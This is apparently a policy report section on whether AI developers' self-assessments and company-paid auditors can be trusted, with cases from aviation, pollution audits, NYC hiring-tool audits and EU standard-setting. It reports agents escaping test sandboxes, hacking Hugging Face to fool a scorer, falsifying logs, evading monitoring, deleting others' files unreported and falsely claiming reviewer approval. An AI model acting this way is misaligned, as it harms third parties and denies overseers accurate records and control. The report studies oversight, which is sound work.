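The hiring tool example compares what the two documents require, not how companies behave under them. The EU's duties for hiring tools have not begun, so nobody knows how many developers will produce a thorough file. The studies of Responsible Care and the White House commitments do not fill this gap, because neither compares a voluntary scheme with a binding version of the same rules. Wang and colleagues note that little evidence of this kind exists for AI because most of the policies are so recent.

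Once the EU duties start, researchers could partly test their effect by comparing hiring tools that have to comply with older ones that don't. Tools already on the market are exempt, so the two groups will compete for a time. The comparison could mislead, because newer tools may be better for other reasons, and the companies with the weakest tools have the most to gain from launching before the deadline.

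Researchers would also need data on outcomes. King and Lenox could judge chemical firms only because a federal law made plants report their emissions, whether or not the owner had joined Responsible Care. The EU's public database will not show shortlisting rates, whereas New York City requires employers to publish the results of bias audits. Without similar figures from Europe, researchers will be able to count the companies that declared their tools compliant but not tell whether applicants were treated more fairly.

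## How accurate developers' own assessments have been

If developers judge their own systems well, their results should broadly agree with outsiders' tests, few serious failures should surprise them, and they should publish bad results as readily as good ones. The evidence is patchy because outsiders rarely run the same tests as developers, and the public sees only the bad results that companies chose to publish or could not hide.

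### Two indexes of company practice

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine leading developers on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. The institute collected public documents up to 3 June and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven researchers and governance experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

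Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI scored highest on risk assessment because it ran a broad set of tests and worked with various outside testers.

The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, and it rewards companies on a few indicators for agreeing or cooperating with it. A company gets credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Both indicators are in an area with ten, so they probably have little effect on the overall grade.

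A more serious problem is that the institute cannot verify what companies report and acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful. A good grade for risk assessment therefore means that a company runs many tests and documents them well, but the results could still be wrong. By the time the institute stopped collecting evidence, an OpenAI team had already seen AI agents reach the internet without permission, but the panel could not have known this because OpenAI disclosed it only later, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

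The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began at Stanford University, measures only how much companies disclose, so a company can score well by publishing a poor assessment. In the December 2025 edition, companies scored 40 points out of 100 on average, down from 58 the year before. The researchers had changed some indicators and added companies, so the fall does not necessarily mean that each company became more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and the effects of their models after release.

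### Outside tests of the same models

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and never reported the deletion.

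OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, both companies use its security platform, so Gray Swan, which ran the test, has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with them. That doesn't show that it favoured them, and it says it publishes every result. But it keeps the test questions private to stop developers training on them, which makes it hard for readers to judge whether the test is fair.

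Developers report their own results in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. These results often measure something different from what outside testers measure. OpenAI replayed real ChatGPT conversations with its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and estimated that 8.6 replies in 100,000 would break its rules on harassment. Gray Swan attacks models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safeguards. It got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons in 1.4 per cent of attempts, or 1,400 in 100,000. The two figures concern different models and harms, but rates this different could both be accurate even for a single model, because most users are not attackers.

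OpenAI also tests its models against jailbreaks, but without the filters that protect the released product, so these results aren't comparable with a test of the complete product either.

GPT-5.6 Sol allows a somewhat closer comparison because several outsiders tested it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating by models on cybersecurity tasks, and The Decoder reported each model's rate. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers biology questions, including some dangerous ones.

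| Tester | What it measured | Result for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Actions in coding tasks that went beyond what the user wanted | More frequent than for GPT-5.5, but "absolute rates remain low" |
| AISI | Attempts to cheat in cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules | 12.6 per cent of runs, compared with 11.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 |
| SecureBio | Refusals of high-risk biology questions | 66 per cent, compared with over 90 per cent for the best models |

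OpenAI and AISI both found that Sol misbehaved more often than its predecessor, though the difference AISI found is small enough to be due to chance. But a reader of OpenAI's summary alone would hardly have expected Sol to try to cheat in one run out of eight, as it did in AISI's test. The tasks may explain this gap, since a model has more reason to cheat on a hard hacking test than on routine coding.

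The biology result is also less favorable than the system card, in which OpenAI called its safeguards "our most robust yet". Both can be true, because OpenAI compared Sol with its own earlier models, while SecureBio compared it with the best models from any company.

When AISI asked models whether they had done anything suspicious, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Any assessor, inside or outside the company, who relies on a model's own account of its behaviour will therefore underestimate how much it cheats.

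Pre-release tests also need to be checked against how models behave after release. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, analysed 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for the research organisation Transluce. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2 per cent. Some falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work. The sessions came from a public dataset and Transluce's own use, so the rates may differ for other users.

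### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident tested OpenAI's judgements of how dangerous its models were and how well it could contain them.

In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 9 July, OpenAI rated the model's hacking ability as "High", below "Critical", the top level in its safety framework. In the company's tests, Sol was "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". When it announced the model, OpenAI said Sol had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not built a complete working attack. It also warned that benchmarks could not capture every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools.

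Agents in OpenAI's test environment had already been reaching the internet for a day when the system card appeared. A research prototype carried out most of the attack that followed. OpenAI never intended to release that model, and the system card did not cover it. Agents running on Sol also took part, and one of them reproduced an attack that other agents had developed and ran code on a Hugging Face server.

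Sol did not carry out the whole attack alone, so the incident doesn't prove that the card was wrong about it. But the card gave the public no information about the model that did most of the damage. Sol was also more dangerous than its rating would suggest when it worked in a group and could use other agents' discoveries.

OpenAI's judgement of its own containment was worse. The technical report that OpenAI published in August describes a series of missed warnings:

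- In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to the cybersecurity test but decided that they did not need to stop it.
- On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service. They shut it down, made repairs and resumed testing two days later.
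- On 19 July, another alarm led staff to the break-in, six days after the main attack had ended.

The leaders who handled the problem on 5 July did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered, although colleagues had seen it in use weeks earlier. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signs could have led to a faster response. Its account suggests poor communication more than a wish to hide bad news, but staff who want to finish a test may also believe too readily that it is safe to continue.

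Ordinary testing can easily miss this kind of failure. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and one of them set up the main message board that the others then joined. Suppose one run in 10,000 produces such an agent. A test of 475 runs, the number AISI used for one model, would miss it about 95 per cent of the time. But a company that launches 30,000 agents would have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one.

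### What OpenAI disclosed and what METR added

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unknown AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved, and it disclosed this a day later. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as trying to get the test answers from Hugging Face.

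Some important details came out slowly. Fortune (2026) noted on 24 July that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's 37-page technical report of 26 August gave a full timeline but omitted the company's instructions to the agents. California sued OpenAI over the incident in November.

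OpenAI also invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and unedited reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

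METR also corrected the explanation of why the agents attacked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. A company that thought the agents were after the answers might only hide its answer keys better, which would not have removed the agents' main motive.

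In about 7 per cent of the records that METR evaluated, agents had successfully falsified some of the evidence of their own actions. The changes were small, but both auditors and developers rely on such records. Assessors now have to consider whether the model, as well as the company, has altered the evidence.

The investigation had significant limits, most of which METR reported itself. OpenAI set the dates it would cover, and the investigation excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response. As a result, most of what the public knows about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR stated that, except where noted, no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Because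 of the volume of material, it relied heavily on AI agents, which it described as often unreliable, to analyse the records.

METR also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this concern had influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, but it stood by its conclusions. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps.

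METR has since called for deeper investigations of such incidents. The Decoder reports that investigators would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and examine whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic misjudged how well it had contained its agents. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents had also reached the internet from supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. Independent testers can make the same mistake. In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents running on the two companies' models took unauthorised actions online during a British government evaluation.

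### Bad news that companies published themselves

Developers sometimes publish unfavourable findings about their own models. OpenAI's system card listed Sol's tendency to exceed its instructions first among the most important things to know about the new models. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher, publicly drew attention to the result, which thezvi called "rather concerning" in *GPT-5.6*. The card also reported that Sol would probably produce forbidden sexual content 40 per cent more often than its predecessor, though the rate would rise only from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent.

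After the break-in, OpenAI searched the records of a training run that had contributed to the prototype. It found that complex cheating had become more common during the run and that training had rewarded it. Outsiders testing the finished model would have seen the behaviour but not where it came from. METR also needed inside access, because it learned the agents' motives from reasoning that only OpenAI had stored.

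These disclosures are good evidence that developers can find serious faults in their own work and are sometimes willing to report them. They do not show how often this happens, because outsiders cannot count the findings companies kept private. OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in was also not entirely voluntary. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and, while investigating it, had found the address of one of OpenAI's internal services, so it might have identified OpenAI without help.

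Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. If METR does this for several models, readers will be able to compare its conclusions with Anthropic's where redactions allow. These comparisons would test self-assessment better than any single incident.

### Choosing the right legal class

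Under the EU AI Act, a developer must judge which legal class its product belongs to. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify a sample of business systems under the draft Act. For a large share of them, it could not tell whether they were high-risk. The unclear cases included systems used in employment and critical infrastructure.

The study shows how much the draft left to judgement. Because appliedAI's researchers did the classifying and had no product to sell, the results are not evidence that developers would judge in their own favour. Legislators have since changed the rules, including by adding the exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk.

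Researchers could measure accuracy by asking developers and independent lawyers to classify the same products and comparing their answers. Once the duties for high-risk systems begin, researchers could also check a sample of the exemptions in the EU's database, though the database would not include products that developers wrongly left unregistered.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation provides a better-documented case, because investigators reconstructed Boeing's decisions after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of a manufacturer's employees do certification work on the agency's behalf while the manufacturer pays their salaries.

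Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. It relied on a single sensor at a time, and in both crashes that sensor gave a false reading. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. But in 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. The US House transportation committee, which investigated the crashes, reported in 2020 that Boeing had not shared this finding with the FAA. Some of the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA had known about it. In an internal survey in 2016, 39 per cent of the employees in this role who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

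Boeing could make MCAS look safe without inventing a test result, by keeping a favourable assumption about pilots and leaving out the test that contradicted it. An AI developer could make its system look safe in a similar way, by assuming that attackers will have little time or skill. It would usually find this easier than Boeing did, because its risk staff do not act for a regulator and it rarely needs official approval before release.

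The 737 MAX is a single case, and investigators studied it closely because it ended in disaster. Many other aircraft that company employees helped to certify have flown safely for decades. The FAA also made mistakes, including letting the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash. But the simulator test shows that a regulator may never hear about evidence that a company's assessment is wrong, even when the company has that evidence and employs people whose job is to protect the public.

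## Whether auditors paid by the companies they audit report honestly

Boeing's certification staff worked for the company whose aircraft they checked. An outside auditor is more independent, but an auditor that the company chooses and pays could still lose its next contract over a harsh report. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in western India, where researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors and then measured whether the auditors reported honestly.

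### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to undergo a yearly audit. The factory hires a private auditor, who visits three times, measures pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. Under the system's formal safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But factories often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

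Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. They randomly selected about half of them for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work. Factories in the old system reported paying 24,000 rupees on average.
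- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to these re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other factories went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers had the colleges re-check a sample of these factories too. The auditors had reported that only 7 per cent of the factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney gas, but 59 per cent exceeded it in the re-checks. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the re-checks.

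Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limits, compared with about 5 per cent in the new system. Some auditing firms worked in both systems at once and reported more pollution in the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few very dirty factories in the old system account for part of this difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The worst polluters made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator usually reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so the others had less reason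 to respond to an honest audit.

### Why the experiment cannot show which change worked

Every factory in the new system got all the changes, so comparing the two groups shows only the combined effect. The sample was too small to test each change separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of the changes would have worked alone. An auditor could accept a higher fee without taking any more measurements. Re-checks would do little if factories could still hire auditors known to be lenient, and a randomly assigned auditor could not do the work properly if the fee didn't cover the cost.

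Two findings give some indication of the separate effects. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation in the new system but not in the old. This comparison was not randomised, so something else could have caused the jump. There is also tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at factories in the old system after a recent re-check of their work, perhaps because they realised re-checks could happen there too.

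The experiment showed that false reporting was widespread in Gujarat even though auditors had to be certified, faced limits on repeat audits and could lose their certificates. Several AI laws rely on similar rules while letting the developer choose and pay the auditor.

But many of the false readings in Gujarat were probably made up, and a second measurement can expose an invented number. An AI auditor may instead face ambiguous evidence about whether a company's safeguards are adequate, and give the company the benefit of the doubt. Re-checks would be less effective against this leniency, because a second auditor could honestly reach a different conclusion.

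### Credit ratings and breast implants

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that were backed by risky mortgages and later lost much of their value. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of the agencies' conflict of interest.

Griffin and Tang examined one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations (securities built from bundles of debts). The agency's internal surveillance team judged the securities more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them, and the difference between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades, so the agency had better information than its ratings reflected. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the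 other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake. Neither study was an experiment, but the second result is what one would expect if fees influenced ratings.

The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants made with industrial silicone. It had appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, to audit its quality system, but the French authorities did not establish the fraud until 2010. Elisabeth Schmitt, a patient in Germany, had her implants removed and sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the auditors would have discovered the wrong silicone if they had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices.

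The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on the case in 2017. According to its press release, *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine the implants or read the manufacturer's business records. If it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. But this duty helps little if the evidence is in records that the auditor does not have to read.

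The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left national law to decide when patients could claim compensation from them. National courts had already disagreed. Before the EU ruling, National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reported that a French court had found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had deceived it, while the German courts that had heard such cases had not found it liable.

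The PIP case is weaker evidence about the effect of payment than the studies of rating agencies, because an auditor that announces its visits and does not examine the product can miss a fraud no matter who pays it. Under the EU AI Act, notified bodies can run their own tests if they find the developer's inadequate, which should make such failures less likely for the few systems they assess.

### New York City's definition of an independent audit

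New York City's Local Law 144 provides the longest record of compulsory audits for commercial AI. The city has enforced the law since July 2023. Employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an independent auditor must not work for the employer or the tool's vendor, have been involved in developing, distributing or using the tool, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either company. The city doesn't approve or list auditors. Either the employer or the vendor can hire the auditor, so the law keeps the arrangement that Duflo and colleagues replaced.

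The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, as in the earlier hiring example, where the ratio for women was 0.6. For tools that produce scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The calculation covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but the auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data.

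Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool scores 0.6 can publish the result and keep using the tool, although discrimination law still applies. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also don't specify how auditors get access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it.

### What employers published

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students searched for audits by 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The students and the researchers who checked their work found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of people. Employers judge for themselves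 whether they meet these conditions, so even a compulsory independent audit can depend on a self-assessment. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the level US agencies treat as a warning sign. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, scored below that level. Several of these auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then did not publish it. The auditors may have reported honestly to their clients, while the public saw mainly the favourable reports.

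Employers have a financial reason to withhold bad results. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation that lasts a year, but a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. The companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed a larger set of 116 audits published by November 2024. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53 per cent of them. Paid auditors therefore sometimes report unfavourable numbers, at least when a law prescribes the calculation and the client publishes the result.

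The data behind those numbers were often poor. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that, where audits disclosed how much was missing, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question. Under a less extreme assumption, the figure was 28 per cent. Some audits used randomly generated scores, and others used test data that gave every group the same selection rate. The city permits test data when there are too few real results, but sets no requirements for its quality.

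One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. They could not tell whether the auditor was lenient or its clients had withheld audits their tools had failed.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. They also found that 75 per cent of test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department responsible. The city agreed to most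 of the recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that the department had become more aggressive in enforcement generally.

The comptroller's review shows that rereading published reports can uncover a lot. Rereading is still a weaker check than repeating the tests, because it could not detect an auditor that had made up plausible numbers.

### How AI evaluators get money and access

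Organisations that test the most capable models rely on a mix of fees, donations and free use of the models. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) describe many evaluators as small and at risk of depending on the companies they assess. They also consider philanthropic funding too small and unpredictable to support the work that governments and the public want.

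Most evaluators need the developer's agreement to get access, however they are funded. Rights of access like those Illinois will give auditors from 2028 would reduce this dependence, but a developer could still hire a different auditor the following year.

### Proposals to break the dependence

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund run by an independent non-profit, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Leading companies might each contribute 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, would help set up the fund and provide initial funding. Evaluators would have to meet eligibility criteria and could work with the same company only for a limited period.

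Another option is for a public body to assign the assessor. In 2026, the EU gave the Commission the job of assigning a notified body to assess a small group of systems at the developer's expense.

| | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, at random | A central pool, at a fixed rate |
| New York City | The employer or vendor | The employer or vendor |
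| Proposed AI fund | The fund | The fund, with money mainly from developers |
| EU systems assigned by the Commission | The Commission | The developer |

The fund is closest to the Gujarat experiment because the company would neither choose its evaluators nor pay them directly. It would be weaker if contributions were voluntary, since a company unhappy with its evaluators could stop contributing or refuse them access. The limit on long partnerships is sensible, but Gujarat's old system also had one. If the Commission assigns assessors, developers cannot shop around for a lenient one, though they still pay the assessor directly.

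Neither arrangement includes Gujarat's random re-checks or its bonus for accuracy. A government institute could repeat a sample of an evaluator's tests without telling the evaluator which ones. The developer would have to preserve the exact version of the model and give a second team access to it, which would add to the cost.

The re-checks would also have to allow for chance. If a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of runs and two honest evaluators each test it 100 times, their results will differ by at least 6 percentage points about one time in five. With 1,000 runs each, a gap that large would almost never occur by chance, so it would be good evidence that the evaluators had tested differently. But one might have used better tools, in which case a bonus for matching the second result could punish the more skilful evaluator.

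Randomly assigning evaluators to AI developers would also be harder, because few organisations can test frontier models. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms in the first year of the experiment. An evaluator that expects to be assigned the same developer again soon may still want to stay on good terms with it.

### Reputation, liability and professional standards

Defenders of company-paid auditing can reply that most auditors have strong reasons to be honest. A company can raise money more easily if investors and lenders trust its auditor. A large auditing firm that covers up fraud for one client may lose many others and may have to pay damages, and individual auditors can lose their licences.

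Duflo and colleagues accept part of this argument. They expect reputation to work better in markets with a few large auditors, and a companion paper found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat. But they think recent US history shows that reputation is not enough without regulatory oversight, even in very concentrated markets.

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. Koivula and Tlaie say it ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Andersen's auditing business collapsed after the scandal, but the risk of severe damage to its reputation had not prevented the failure. Koivula and Tlaie also cite research on financial auditing which found that incentives like Andersen's systematically bias results in management's favour.

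In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which can investigate and fine auditors, and restricted the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audit. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the US financial regulator supported making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not require it. Modern financial auditing is therefore evidence for company payment combined with public supervision, and most AI evaluators are not yet publicly supervised.

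Mistakes also damage an auditor's reputation only if someone discovers them. A bankruptcy can expose false accounts, but a lenient bias audit or a poor test for a rare catastrophe might go unnoticed for years. Liability requires a court to decide what the auditor should have checked, which proved difficult in the PIP cases. Detailed professional standards would help courts and clients decide this, but many standards for AI are still unfinished.

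## Who writes the standards that assessments are measured against

Even an honest assessment is only as strict as the standard it applies. The hiring tool in the earlier example passed its bias test because its developer had chosen a lenient limit. A good standard could set such limits for all developers. But AI companies help write the standards, and a company that would benefit from a lenient assessment would also benefit from a lenient standard.

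### How the EU makes a harmonised standard

The European Commission begins by sending a formal request to a European standards organisation. For high-risk AI systems it chose CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. It left out a third organisation, ETSI. According to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, the Commission did so because it thought US and Chinese companies had become dominant there.

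CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. Experts join it through their national standards bodies and draft the standards in working groups. Each draft then goes out for public comment. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), people in member countries can comment even if they don't belong to their national body. Finally, the national bodies vote on the text.

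Commission officials attend the committee's meetings as observers and advise on the law, but do not draft or vote. Once a standard is finished, the Commission decides whether it properly reflects the AI Act. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said its checklist includes reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. The Commission had previously used the consultancy Ernst & Young, which has people on JTC 21, to assess draft standards in other fields, but it is using its own staff to assess the AI standards.

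The Commission cites the standards it approves in the EU's Official Journal. A standard must be cited there before developers that follow it are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Member states and the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

### One standard so far

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025 (European Parliament Research). When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

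The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July 2026. The October date that European Parliament Research gives is when the standard was cited in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates that citation to 14 October.

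EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity only for the quality management system that Article 17 requires. The developer of a hiring tool can use the standard to show that it has proper testing procedures and has made particular staff responsible, but not that the tool treats women fairly. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to the Code of Practice instead, which gives no presumption of conformity.

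Even a complete set of standards might not settle how much bias is acceptable. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many participants preferred standards based on best practice to enforceable requirements. A standard on bias could have the developer compare shortlisting rates and record the result without setting a limit on the difference. Such a standard would still be useful if it also specified the measure and the sample size.

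### Who sits on the committee

The public cannot look up whom JTC 21's members work for. CEN and CENELEC publish no list of members, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or employer. Even the committee's internal website shows only which national body appointed each expert.

Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who said they took part in JTC 21, and added others whose involvement was clear from colleagues' posts, conference biographies and similar material. It found 143 people, of whom 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, but Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the list.

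The count from LinkedIn may overstate industry's share, because consultants have a commercial reason to advertise a seat on the committee and civil servants have less reason to mention one. The list is also incomplete, since it has 143 people and the Commission put the membership at more than 200. If there were exactly 200 members, including everyone on the list, companies and consultancies would have between 39 and 68 per cent of the seats, depending on who the other 57 were.

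The European Commission has given two different accounts of the experts' makeup. In January 2025, its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledged that industry had a majority, which it called a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. A year later, the Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, citing a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had launched in March 2025. The Commission did not give the response rate or explain who counted as independent, a category that might have included freelance consultants with industry clients.

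### Seats and influence

A company's influence also depends on votes and staff time. The national bodies vote on the standards, and a multinational can join the body in every country where it has a branch. Four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests receive EU funding to take part, but they cannot vote. In the Dutch committee on AI, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry. In the British committee, two of 89 came from civil society.

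One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had made very similar points and turned out to have the same line manager. An officer on a national committee said that five people at most actually write the standards. These accounts come from anonymous interviews, so they illustrate how a company could multiply its influence but not how often this happens.

Corporate Europe Observatory also describes a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, in which large technology companies failed to get what they wanted. The standard already existed when JTC 21 began work on quality management, and the Microsoft employee who had edited it also became JTC 21's editor for the subject. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large technology companies pushed hard for the EU to use it. But under the standard, risk means risk to the organisation,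 so a company could have weighed harm to job applicants against its own profits. The Commission ruled it unsuitable, and JTC 21 went through it line by line, keeping only what fitted the Act.

The dispute held up work on quality management for more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that companies were delaying on purpose, but offered no proof. The employers' federation BusinessEurope (2026) instead blames court rulings about standards, which it says complicated the drafting and made companies less willing to take part. The EU postponed the high-risk duties partly because the standards were late, which benefited developers whatever caused the delay.

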